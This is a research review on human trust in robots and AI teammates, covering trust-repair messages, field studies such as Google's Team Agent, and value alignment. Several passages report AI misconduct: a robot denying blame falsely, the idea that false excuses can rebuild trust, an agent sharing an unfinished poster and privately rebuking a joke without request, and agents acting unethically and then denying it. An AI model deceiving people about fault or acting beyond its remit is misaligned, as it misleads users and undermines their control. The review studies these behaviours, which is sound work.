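After a failure, an agent can try to repair trust with words. Esterwood and Robert tested this with a simulated warehouse robot that picks up ten boxes, one at a time. A person checks each box's serial number against the one on a screen and accepts or rejects the box. The robot picks the wrong box three times and gives the same message after each mistake. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) explains how each kind of message might work.

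| Repair | The robot's message | How it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time." | It encourages forgiveness |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong." | It misinforms the person about who is to blame |
| Explanation | "I see, that was the wrong serial number." | It informs the person about what happened |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box." | It turns attention from the past to the future |

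In preliminary results from 164 people, the choice of message had no detectable effect on ratings of the robot's ability. Explanations led to higher integrity ratings than denials did, and promises led to the highest benevolence ratings.

*Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) reports a later experiment, which the university says had 240 participants. It found that after three mistakes, no message had fully restored the robot's perceived ability, integrity or overall trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises did restore its perceived benevolence, about equally well, but denials did not.

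A person with calibrated trust might have reacted similarly. A robot that picks the wrong box three times in ten isn't very good at its job, and a message that restored trust in its ability would have encouraged over-reliance. The mistakes weren't evidence of ill will, so it makes sense that ratings of benevolence recovered. The lasting drop in integrity ratings is harder to justify for an honest mistake, but it fits the earlier finding that people also see unreliable robots as having less integrity.

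The set-up may explain why some messages did badly. Participants could see that the serial numbers didn't match, so the denial was plainly false. The robot that promised to do better then made two more mistakes. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which summarises research on repair, notes that trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler repairs. A promise is therefore risky for an agent that can't fix the cause of the problem.

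In both experiments, participants rated the robot's trustworthiness only once, at the end, so the messages may have worked after the first mistake and then lost their effect. Esterwood describes another experiment that measured trust after each of three mistakes. The repairs made a significant difference only after the second. The effect of promises also depended on how positive people already felt about robots. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that when a robot keeps making mistakes, trust may not have time to recover before the next one.

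Researchers disagree about whether a robot should accept the blame. *WSM-Aware HRI* describes experiments in which apologies that accepted responsibility led to better trust outcomes than denials. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions during a navigation task. The most effective explanation blamed outside circumstances, and the least effective admitted a failure of integrity. People may accept an outside cause if it is plausible but reject it if the evidence in front of them contradicts it, as in the warehouse. A false excuse that worked would restore trust by misleading people about the agent.

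These repairs seem to help very little overall. Esterwood and Robert pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared a repair with no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood says in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) that the overall effect is "so small that it's not practically meaningful." He concludes that researchers need a different approach.

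The warehouse experiments may not show how people would react when more is at stake. Participants' points didn't affect their pay, and they could reject any wrong box before it reached the conveyor belt, so they were hardly vulnerable to the robot, although vulnerability is central to the definition of trust. People who depend on an agent for their safety may find an apology even less satisfactory, or they may give more attention to an explanation of when the failure is likely to happen again.

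### Does partner-like language discourage checking?

A friendly manner or a humanlike appearance can also lead people to trust an agent before it has done anything to earn their trust. This extra trust has no basis unless the agent also performs better.

The evidence on whether a humanlike appearance affects a robot's ability to repair trust is mixed. Esterwood and Robert gave half their participants a humanoid robot and the other half a robotic arm, and both robots made the same mistakes. The humanoid tended to receive higher integrity ratings than the arm after an explanation, but lower ones after an apology, a denial or a promise. These differences were not statistically significant. If they are real, people may expect more of a humanlike robot and judge it more harshly when it falls short, particularly when it breaks a promise.

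Ratings don't show whether people check an agent's work. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) observed checking directly in *Do You Trust It... or Check It?*, a study of 12 children aged eight to ten. The children played a biology game in which they read a card, made a judgement and then received a partly wrong suggestion from an AI agent. They could accept the suggestion, question it or look for evidence among the game's clues.

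All the children received the same suggestions, but in different styles. The partner-like agent used phrases such as "Let's take a look together", while the tool-like agent gave task information without emotional or humanlike expressions. A third version switched between the two styles. Each group had four children.

In a study by Liu and colleagues, all four children with the partner-like agent questioned its wrong suggestion. The study reports five outcomes for the four children with the tool-like agent: two looked for evidence, one questioned the agent and two made no choice. The only child who accepted the wrong suggestion had the agent that switched styles.

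Friendly language didn't make these children uncritical. Average ratings of trust and reliance were 3.25 for both the partner-like and tool-like agents, and children in both groups were highly aware that the AI could be wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that social language encourages children to disagree openly, while neutral language leads them towards the evidence. The study had only four children per group, so this is only an idea to test in a larger one.

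The wording also did little to make the agent seem like a partner. Children rated the partner-like agent 3.00 as a partner, compared with 2.75 for the tool-like one, and rated both 4.50 as a tool. Stronger cues, such as a face, a name or weeks of friendly conversation, might have more effect.

Children can question an agent's suggestion without checking it. Of the five children who questioned it, three identified the conceptual error, one referred to evidence in the game and one simply disagreed. The game also listed questioning as an option, so children could tell that the suggestion might be wrong. Most chatbots don't interrupt users to offer this choice, so the study can't show whether a friendly agent would make children less cautious in ordinary use.

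Adults may also react to humanlike language in different ways. Liu and colleagues cite research in which humanlike cues made trust in an agent more resilient, and other research in which humanlike descriptions of a system didn't necessarily increase trust. More resilient trust helps when a good agent makes a rare mistake, but it also means people take longer to start checking a poor one.

The agent that switched styles was designed to calibrate the child's trust during the game. After each exchange, it scored trust from what the child wrote and chose, how the child interacted and how long the answer took, then combined this with the previous score. If the result suggested over-reliance, the agent became more tool-like and offered evidence. If the child seemed disengaged, it became more encouraging. The score doesn't account for whether the agent's suggestion was right. That does little harm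 in a game where the researchers planted the error, but elsewhere the score wouldn't distinguish a child who accepts good advice from one who accepts bad advice.

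## What happens when agents join real teams?

Most of the experiments described so far brought strangers together for a single session, on a task the researchers had invented. A real team has established habits, unfinished projects and a manager, and its members have to deal with the later consequences of an agent's mistakes. O'Neill and colleagues, whose searches ended in 2020, found no field study that met their criteria. Researchers have since placed agents in real workplaces and classrooms, though some of the largest studies measure what people produce with an agent and provide little evidence about whether they accept it.

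### An agent with its own account

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Google put into more than 20 of its own teams. Over five months, the teams and the agent exchanged more than 41,000 conversational turns, of which over 11,000 were the agent's responses.

Team Agent, as the researchers call it, had its own account, so a team could give it access to chats, documents and code just as it would a new colleague. People could tag it to ask for help, but it could also act without being asked, for example by filing bugs (reports of software faults), scheduling meetings, commenting on documents or sending private messages. Its instructions were to be friendly and sociable, so as to encourage people to treat it as a teammate. Each team had a separate copy with its own memory. Team Agent was much closer to the everyday idea of a teammate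 than the photograph-labelling assistants in many laboratory studies.

The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams in June and July 2026. Eleven of them were software engineers, and the other six were researchers and programme or product managers. They had used the agent for between a week and five months. The researchers deliberately chose people with good and bad opinions of it, so the balance of opinion in the interviews doesn't show how popular it was.

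Google built the agent and ran the study, and the agent's developers are among the paper's authors. The researchers who did the interviews joined after the agent was in use and had no part in designing it. They alone recruited the participants, designed the study, analysed the interviews and decided how to frame the paper. The developers saw only the findings and anonymised quotations, but they reviewed the finished paper and contributed to its technical details.

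The interviewers explained this separation to participants to encourage them to speak freely. The separation can't remove all pressure, since everyone involved had the same employer, but many of the published findings are unflattering to the agent. A more serious limitation is that the findings rest on what people remembered and chose to say, and the researchers did not use the chat logs to check how often the reported problems happened.

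### The poster, the vice-president and the joke

One participant had an unfinished poster in the team's shared folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the participant said it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted the link to the poster. It had permission to open the file, and a literal reading of the conversation might suggest that people wanted to see it. A human colleague would have understood from "can't wait to show you" that the participant wasn't ready to share the poster yet.

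In another team, the agent tagged the vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. Qadri and colleagues suggest that it equated belonging to the organisation with taking part in the daily repair work.

The agent also took a sarcastic joke in a team chat seriously and sent a private message objecting to its language and mood. The developers had included such coaching to encourage healthy communication, but it shocked several participants. One said they now felt they had to be positive all the time or the agent would complain to them.

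Mistakes about documents wasted more time. The agent treated every file as current, so it quoted old notes as if they were settled policy and reported differences between successive drafts as contradictions. One team arrived in the morning to find notifications about a series of these comments, and several developers had to stop work to deal with them.

In joint activity theory's terms, the agent lacked common ground. It had the files and messages, but not the unwritten rules everyone else followed when using them. Writing those rules down is difficult. To protect privacy, the developers prevented the agent from using anything people told it privately when it acted in the group chat. One participant pointed out that this made it less useful, because a good programme manager lets private conversations guide what they do in a group without repeating them. Another said that even engineers sometimes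 couldn't tell which information they should share widely.

The agent also harmed how people dealt with each other. When colleagues were having a lively discussion, the agent would suggest a meeting to resolve it, and they then had to awkwardly turn down a meeting neither had asked for. One participant found that requests for help in the chat went unanswered because the agent had reacted to them and everyone assumed someone was handling them. Others moved sensitive conversations, such as ones about hiring, to channels the agent couldn't see. Cooke's drone crews had already shown that an agent can make people share less with each other, and at Google some people did so because they felt watched.

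The agent also did some things well. When a technical lead asked it for a good design document, it found one that had been posted a month earlier and then lost in the chat, and the leads approved it. On its own initiative, it also politely asked two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to continue in a side thread, and it found a software fault in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried. An agent that acted only on request would have caused fewer problems, but it would probably have missed both opportunities.

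### Earning autonomy

Participants often compared the agent to a new employee. Teams give a junior colleague easy tasks first and harder ones as they do well, but Team Agent had most of its powers from the first day. One participant complained, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." The same person said they might accept more initiative from an agent that had first shown it could follow instructions.

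Some teams introduced these stages themselves. One kept the agent to low-stakes tasks in its internal chat, where colleagues could correct its mistakes before anyone else saw them. Another tried it only in small, contained projects. By contrast, one participant learned early not to trust the agent and began to ignore it, so it had no way to show any improvement.

Starting small works with people partly because someone who handles easy tasks sensibly will probably be sensible about harder ones. This agent's abilities were more uneven. One participant said that an agent can be excellent at finding faults in code and still get all the social norms wrong, a combination that is rare in people. A team therefore can't learn much from an agent's good bug reports about whether it will share an unfinished poster. To calibrate its trust, the team would have to extend the agent's freedom separately for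 each kind of action.

It was also hard to tell whether the agent had learned anything. When one participant told it to respond less often, it agreed, but the participant couldn't find out whether or where it had stored the instruction.

Consent also mattered. People who felt their team had chosen the agent were patient with its failures and described it as an experiment or even a puppy. A participant who felt it had been "thrust upon us" objected to almost everything it did. Every team member had signed an agreement before the agent joined, and each team had a list of people it could message privately, but another participant didn't remember anybody agreeing to private messages. Signing an agreement at the start evidently doesn't guarantee that people feel they had a choice, especially if a team administrator sets up the details for them.

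Qadri and colleagues conclude that designers should give an agent its powers gradually and that teams should decide for themselves whether to adopt one. Both recommendations are plausible, but the study didn't compare teams that introduced the agent gradually with teams that gave it full autonomy at once. People who came to dislike the agent may also remember having less say in its arrival, which could explain the link between consent and patience.

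### A friendly colleague or an intrusive one

People at the same company, using the same software, disagreed about the agent's personality. One team named it, called it "she" and said it had a soul, and one member trusted it more because it was sociable. Another participant had never imagined that it would try to be their friend, and said a human assistant wouldn't send emojis to keep up the boss's self-esteem. Some also disliked its praise, which they attributed to language models' tendency to flatter.

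A rebuke from the agent could win people over. An engineering lead once told the agent, in a channel the whole team could read, to stop talking. The agent replied privately that it appreciated direct feedback but, as a team member, would prefer to get it in private. The lead was impressed and showed the message to the group, and a participant from the team concluded, "It has a feeling." The private message about the joke was much the same behaviour, yet it had "freaked" a participant out. The reactions may have differed because the agent was defending itself to the lead, whereas with the joke it was policing a conversation between people.

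Qadri and colleagues recommend letting each team set the agent's personality. This would help where teams differ, as these teams clearly did, but it can't satisfy two colleagues in the same chat who want opposite things.

The interviews also support the distinction between relying on an agent and calling it a teammate. The participant who described Team Agent as a "lifesaver" was also one of the firmest in refusing to call it a teammate, saying that teammates are human.

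### Five weeks with the same teammate

The Google interviews captured people's opinions at one moment. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 48 students in 17 teams over several weeks of an undergraduate course. Each week, the teams spent about ten minutes discussing a problem in an online chat with Alex Ivy, an agent built on a Google language model. The agent decided for itself when to speak.

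The researchers randomly assigned a Cognitive Agent to nine teams and a Supportive Agent to eight. The Cognitive Agent asked "what if" questions when a team agreed too quickly. The Supportive Agent invited quiet members to speak and acknowledged overlooked contributions, but it was not allowed to propose solutions or judge ideas. After each session, students rated how helpful the agent was. They also rated their team's collaboration, meaning whether members combined different ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements.

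Students found the Supportive Agent less helpful in every session, and the difference was large (a Hedges' g of 1.57, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.66). But while teams with the Supportive Agent rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did at the start, they rated it higher by the end. To test whether chance could explain this crossover, the researchers shuffled the two labels among the 17 teams 10,000 times, and a crossover this strong appeared in only about 1.5% of the shuffles. Students' use of positive words in their recorded spoken reflections after each session showed the same pattern.

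In the first week, the Supportive Agent seemed unhelpful and its teams seemed to work less well together. By the last session, the agent still seemed unhelpful, but its teams no longer seemed to work less well together.

It's less clear that the Supportive Agent caused the improvement. Some students called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man", and the teams that found their agent least helpful tended to improve most (a correlation of 0.64). They may have bonded over putting up with it. Nixon and colleagues take this explanation as seriously as the idea that the agent gradually drew in quieter members, and 17 teams are too few to distinguish the two. Since every team had an agent, the study also can't show whether either version was better than no agent. The researchers changed the agent's design after the first session and left out the third session because of a technical fault, though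 both changes affected the two groups alike.

Students' trust in AI before the course didn't predict how helpful they found the agent, but they rated it more helpful in sessions when it wrote more. But at Google, one participant complained of a "talkative intern". An agent's contribution is probably more welcome in a ten-minute discussion that has gone quiet than in a chat where people are trying to work.

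Students who worked with the Supportive Agent also used words such as "teammate" more often in their reflections, although they found it less useful. Word counts can't show that they accepted the agent as a teammate, because the counts include complaints as well as praise. But the result does show that more frequent use of partnership language doesn't always come with a higher opinion of an agent's usefulness.

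### More output, with or without a partner

Two large field experiments are often relevant to the business case for AI teammates. In the first, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026), 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day in 2024 developing ideas for real products in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one specialist from research and development and one from the commercial side. Independent experts rated the proposals without knowing how people had produced them.

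The table compares each group with people who worked alone without AI. All figures are in standard deviations, and the emotion figures show changes from before to after the task.

| Group | Quality of proposal | Positive emotions | Negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, no AI | +0.24 | +0.27 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | +0.64 | −0.24 |

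One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. AI also replaced some of the expertise a partner would have brought. Specialists working alone without AI tended to propose technical or commercial ideas that matched their own background, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. Adding AI to a pair didn't significantly improve the average quality of its proposals, but about 15% of the proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 6% from people working alone without AI.

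Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the tool a teammate because it provided several benefits of having one, but the experiment did not measure whether participants regarded it as a member of the team. The tool answered prompts in a chat window and had no role of its own. Participants reported their emotions, but not their feelings about the AI, so these reports are also weak evidence of acceptance. Participants had also enrolled in a programme to learn about generative AI, so those who got to use it had an extra reason to be enthusiastic.

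In many of the proposals written in the experiment, over three quarters of the sentences came almost unchanged from the AI, though some participants used none of its text. Yet people with AI were less confident that their proposal would rank in the top tenth. They also chose the best of their own five initial ideas only about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI. Heavy use of the AI therefore didn't mean great confidence in the result, and it may have weakened people's own judgement.

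The agent in the second experiment was more like a partner. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) had 2,234 people create online advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each worked for 40 minutes with another person or with an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent could chat, write, edit, and choose or generate images. It could do everything a human partner could except submit the finished advertisement. Participants didn't learn until afterwards which kind of partner they had.

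People working with the agent each submitted 50% more advertisements than people in human pairs, though human pairs, with two workers, still submitted more per team. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the individual difference came from the agent's help and how much from the time human pairs spent coordinating. Raters preferred the text from human-agent pairs and the images from human pairs. Neither group's advertisements did better overall when the researchers ran about 2,000 of them on the social network X, where users saw them about 4.9 million times.

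How people behaved towards their partner is more revealing than how much they produced:

- They sent an agent 56% more messages than they sent a human, and a larger share of those messages were about the task. Human partners received a larger share of friendly or emotional messages.
- They made 73% fewer direct changes to the text when they had an agent, and left 58% of the writing to it. In human pairs, each person's partner does 50% on average by definition.
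- When they praised the agent's work, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points in the minutes around the praise. Praise had no significant effect of this kind in human pairs.

Most people directed the agent more than they negotiated with it. Afterwards, 94.5% said they had thought their partner was an AI or were undecided. Those who recognised the agent kept more strictly to the task. Friendly conversation was associated with higher productivity in human pairs and with lower-rated advertisements in human-agent pairs. This is only a correlation, and people whose work was going badly may have chatted more. But it fits the pooled evidence that people rely on an agent as they would on a person while doing less for its benefit. Ju and Aral see the businesslike tone as a sensible adaptation, because an agent doesn't need encouragement.

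These experiments show that people can gain a lot from an agent by delegating to it, without any of the mutual consideration that partnership usually involves. The gains aren't guaranteed, though. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory study in which teams did worse with an AI that was better than humans at the task, because trust and coordination suffered. Participants in both field experiments also worked in 2024 with models that have since been replaced, so the weaknesses the researchers found, such as poor choice of images, may no longer apply.

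### Does it help to introduce the agent as a teammate?

Companies that sell workplace agents often call them teammates. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether presenting an AI this way makes a difference. About 150 people read a description of a working day in recruitment or research and imagined it was theirs. The description presented the AI to some as a tool and to others as a teammate that communicated with them and depended on their work.

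Describing the AI as a teammate rather than a tool made almost no difference to how people rated it. On a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate), people who read about a tool gave it an average of 28, and those who read about a teammate gave it 31. This fits the 1996 desert survival experiment, in which calling a computer a member of the blue team also had no detectable effect. Hoffmann and colleagues think their two descriptions may have been too similar, partly because the teammate showed no emotion.

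People who, for their own reasons, saw the AI as a teammate expected a more cohesive team, and the correlation was very strong (0.80). But the two questionnaires overlap. In one, people say whether "the AI and I together form a social unit", and in the other, whether they have a good relationship with the AI. Someone who agrees with the first will almost certainly agree with the second, so the correlation doesn't show that regarding an AI as a teammate makes a team more cohesive. The analysis was also exploratory, and nobody in the study worked with an AI.

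Employers therefore can't rely on the word "teammate" to make people feel that an agent is one. Even the friendly persona at Google, which went well beyond a label, attracted some people and put others off.

### Which work, and under whose authority?

For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao and colleagues at Stanford University asked American workers about the tasks in their own occupations. Workers were positive about agents automating 46.1% of the tasks, even after considering possible job losses and how much they enjoyed the work. They mostly wanted to hand over repetitive or low-value tasks.

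The 46% is a share of tasks, not workers, so it doesn't mean that 46% of people welcome agents. Wanting to be rid of a task is also different from wanting to share it, so the researchers developed a five-level Human Agency Scale, which describes how much a person needs to be involved for a task to be done well. Unlike the levels of automation for self-driving cars, which are based on what the machine does, this scale is based on what is left for the person. The researchers found serious mismatches between workers' wishes and experts' views of what agents can do.

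Google employees used Team Agent for similar chores, such as keeping track of changing projects and passing information between teams. They disagreed much more about authority, including who should be in charge of the agent. One participant compared it to an intern with nine people telling it what to do, a problem that single-user software doesn't have.

The other difficulty was whether the agent could direct people. One participant said people don't want to be "babysat" by an agent, but also wanted it to challenge them as a good programme manager would. Another was glad when it pointed out privately that their work had drifted from the team's plan. Some accepted reminders and corrections about the work, but participants resisted feedback on a person's conduct or career more strongly. Two thought such feedback should come only from a human, and one of them called it a manager's job. A manager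 saw one exception: if they behaved badly in the team chat and nobody dared to say so, it would be useful if the agent did.

These preferences depend on more than the agent's capability. One participant wanted to keep making decisions because employees are paid to make them. Another thought people should keep some tasks that an agent could do, because people improve and get promoted by doing them. A more capable agent might make both participants more reluctant to hand over work.

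Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of these views are. Google's engineers also have more control over an agent than most workers would. Their teams could remove Team Agent from a chat, withdraw its access to a document or hide a message from it with a tag. If an agent sets someone's shifts, that person may have to follow its instructions whatever they think of it, and an employer who saw only the compliance could easily mistake it for acceptance.

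## Does an agent have to share a person's values to be trusted?

An agent that schedules shifts has to weigh the employer's costs against the staff's free time. A worker may distrust the agent because of how it makes that trade-off, even if it never makes a mistake. Trust would then depend on the agent's values as well as its performance.

*A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (2019) gives a reason to expect shared values to matter for trust. Agents will meet new situations, where past experience is a poor guide to how far to trust them, and shared values could help people decide. For example, a client who values beauty can expect a beautiful design from an architect who values it too. People seem to judge institutions in this way. *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021) cites a study of wildfire management in which Colorado residents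 trusted the responsible agency more when its values seemed similar to their own.

### A robot with two priorities

Engineers often represent values as a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes. Shreyas Bhat and his colleagues used one in a simulated military search. A soldier, played by the participant, checks 40 buildings for gunmen. A drone reports the chance of a threat in each building, and a robot then recommends either going straight in or sending an armoured vehicle first. The vehicle protects the soldier but takes time to arrive. The score for each building is:

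reward = −(w × health lost) − ((1 − w) × time lost)

The weight w runs from 0 (only time matters) to 1 (only health matters). In the computer simulations, a soldier who meets a gunman unprotected loses 10 units of health, and using the vehicle takes 10 units of time. If the chance of a threat is p, the average weighted loss is 10wp for going straight in and 10(1 − w) for using the vehicle, so the vehicle is the better choice when p is greater than (1 − w)/w. A soldier with a weight of 0.8 wants the vehicle when the chance of a threat is above 25%, and one with a weight of 0.6 wants it when the chance is above 67%. At a weight of 0.5 or below, the vehicle is never the better choice.

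The robot can use inverse reinforcement learning to work out from a soldier's choices how they weigh safety against speed. It starts with a guess about which weights are likely and revises it after each building. It has to allow for trust, because people may follow advice they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Suppose trust is high and the robot advises going straight in. The model might predict that a cautious soldier will agree 92% of the time and a hurried one 98%, so agreement does almost nothing to distinguish them. A refusal is more informative, because the cautious soldier is four times as likely to refuse (8% versus 2%).

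This kind of weight is much narrower than what people usually mean by values. It covers one trade-off in one task, so it is closer to a goal than to a lasting priority.

### Good and bad first guesses

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) compared three versions of the robot. The non-learner assumed that the person had the same weights as the robot. The non-adaptive learner estimated the person's weights and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but based its recommendations on its own fixed weights. The adaptive learner adopted the person's weights. Each participant completed one mission with each version and reported their trust after every building.

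In the first experiment, with 30 students, the robot started from an estimate based on earlier participants, most of whom cared more about health than time. In the second, with 24 other students, it treated every weight as equally likely.

| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informed start** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
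| Intention to rely on the robot (seven-point scale) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Uninformed start** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (seven-point scale) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With an informed start, adapting to the person brought no benefit. The only significant difference was that people were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that even small adjustments may have made the robot harder to predict. With an uninformed start, adapting raised trust, agreement and willingness to rely on the robot, and participants found the work less frustrating.

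The starting point matters because a robot that starts with roughly the right weights has little to correct. One that starts with the wrong weights keeps giving advice the person disagrees with, and each recommendation they disagree with counts against it. The results also suggest that having the right weights matters more than adapting, since the non-learner earned more trust in the first experiment (0.73) than the adaptive learner did in the second (0.65), although different people took part.

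The researchers scored team performance by each participant's own stated priorities, and it did not differ significantly in either experiment. Participants in the second experiment still thought they had performed better with the adaptive learner. They had the drone's report and could usually decide for themselves, so the adaptive learner may mostly have learned to recommend what they already planned to do, and following such advice is hardly reliance. A robot that repeats a person's own judgement may gain trust without being any more useful, although the samples were too small to rule out a modest improvement in performance.

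The same figures show that people will often follow an agent they don't much trust. Participants in the second experiment rated their trust in the non-learner at only 0.42 but still followed about 28 of its 40 recommendations.

### Why the level of risk matters

In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) used simulated people to test when a mismatch between a robot's weights and a person's reduces trust. Trust in a mismatched robot fell sharply when threats were common, but when threats were rare, trust stayed high whether or not the weights matched.

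The arithmetic helps explain why. Suppose the soldier's weight on health is 0.8 and the robot's is 0.5, so the soldier wants the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat is above 25% and the robot practically never recommends it. In a quiet town, most of the drone's readings are low, so the two usually agree, and going in without the vehicle usually turns out well. In a dangerous town, they disagree about many buildings, and a soldier who follows the robot's advice gets hurt. A mismatch can be harmless at any level of risk if the soldier cares more about time than health, because that soldier doesn't want the vehicle either.

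Shared values did not guarantee trust in the simulation. When the robot and the simulated person were both extremely cautious, trust was generally low, because the robot planned for what might happen but the person judged it by the actual outcome. If the robot sends for the vehicle and the building turns out to be empty, the wait looks like a waste of time, even to someone who would have made the same choice.

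The finding about risk remains a hypothesis about real people. The simulated people followed a version of Guo and Yang's trust model, which assumes that trust falls whenever the robot's advice turns out worse for the person than the alternative. The result largely follows from that assumption. Bhat and colleagues also report an experiment with 24 students, but its figures are identical to those from the uninformed start above, so it isn't independent confirmation. Because all its missions had threats in 23 of the 40 buildings, the experiment supports the claim that adapting helps when risk is high, but it can't show that a mismatch does no harm when risk is low.

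### Similar values or a good impression?

Mehrotra and colleagues studied values in the broader sense. They asked 89 people how much each of ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and achievement, mattered to them. They created five agents for each person. The first promoted the person's two most important values, the second the next two, and so on. Each agent advised the participant on entering a building to rescue a hostage. All five reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, but the rest of their advice differed. For example, an agent that promoted security and self-direction let participants choose their own equipment but told them to hand the kidnapper to the police.

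People trusted an agent more if they thought its values were similar to their own. The correlation was moderate (0.46), and perceived similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust. More than 72% chose to enter the building with the agent they had rated highest on both trust and value similarity. Of the 55 people who explained their choice, 42% mentioned common values and 23% said the advice was balanced.

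But participants rated the second and third agents closer to their own values than the first, which was designed to be the most similar. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that some values people generally hold dear, such as universalism, seemed irrelevant to a hostage rescue, where security mattered more. Participants may also have read values into the advice that its writers hadn't intended. The study shows that trust is correlated with *perceived* similarity, but leaves open whether actual similarity has any effect.

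The correlation could have arisen in several ways. People may trust an agent because it seems to share their values, or they may like its advice or manner and then assume it shares their values. As with the Hanabi ratings, people's general impression of an agent may also have shaped all their answers about it.

Good results could also make an agent seem to share a person's values. A soldier who comes through a search unharmed may conclude that the robot cares about safety, even if the soldier was safe only because the town was quiet. None of these studies tested this directly. A test would need agents whose results and priorities vary independently, including one that shares the person's priorities but gets bad results by chance.

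In *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025), language-model agents with more similar values gave each other higher ratings for trust and closeness. Such simulations can't settle whether an agent has to share a person's values to be trusted, because language models learn from what people write and may only be reproducing a common belief that like-minded people trust each other.

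In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) varied agents' awareness of values. In their experiment, 17 people chose keywords for pictures alongside two robot heads. One robot commented on a picture's colours, for example, while the other said it was wonderful to have someone to take care of you. Participants could tell which robot was more aware of values. They looked at it more and thought it more loyal, but their choices showed no clear preference for its opinion. When both robots disagreed with them, they changed their answer in about a quarter of cases. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate preference. Still, the results suggest that talking about human values may improve an agent's image without making people follow its advice.

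### The same accident for two reasons

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about cause, because the experiment kept the outcome the same and changed only the reason for it. In two simulated military missions, 44 students followed a partner who was supposed to guide them around explosives. The partner was a human soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the other half. In both missions, an explosive went off harmlessly a few metres ahead. The partner explained in one mission that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, and in the other that it had chosen the quickest route, despite the danger, because they were losing time.

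Participants rated the partner from 1 to 5 at three points in each mission.

| | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error** | | | |
| Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| **Choice** | | | |
| Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

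After an error, ratings of benevolence and integrity returned almost to where they had started. After a deliberate choice, the integrity rating did not recover and the benevolence rating fell further. Ratings of ability partly recovered in both cases. The pattern was the same for the human and the robot, which conflicts with the earlier finding that people forgive machines' failures less readily.

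So learning that an agent has different priorities can reduce trust, even if the outcome is the same. Part of the effect follows almost by definition, since benevolence here includes acting in the participant's best interest, and the partner with different priorities had just admitted putting something else first. The explanations also differed in that the partner that made an error admitted it had failed, which may have worked as an apology, while the other partner defended its decision.

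Participants were told to search the area as thoroughly and quickly as possible, so the partner that chose speed was pursuing one of the goals they had been given. They liked this partner less than the one that made an error, but were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission. People may object to an agent's priorities and still consider it useful.

### When an AI teammate acts unethically

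Some values are so widely shared that an agent can offend almost anyone by ignoring them. *Towards Ethical AI* (Schelble, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 40 teams, each made up of two people and an autonomous teammate. Each team completed three simulated missions. In every mission, the agent acted either ethically or unethically, then apologised or denied responsibility.

People trusted the unethical agent significantly less than the ethical one, and they also trusted the team as a whole less. Neither apologies nor denials effectively restored trust. The agent's ethics made no difference to the team's score, and the unethical agents were faster. This is evidence that trust can fall for moral reasons alone.

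People may judge some ethical violations to be worse than others without losing more trust in the agent. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, Textor, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had people read scenarios in which an AI teammate recommended actions that either followed or broke ethical principles. The kind of principle the teammate broke affected how unethical it seemed, but not how much people trusted it. Perhaps people take any serious violation as a sign that the agent lacks limits they had assumed it had.

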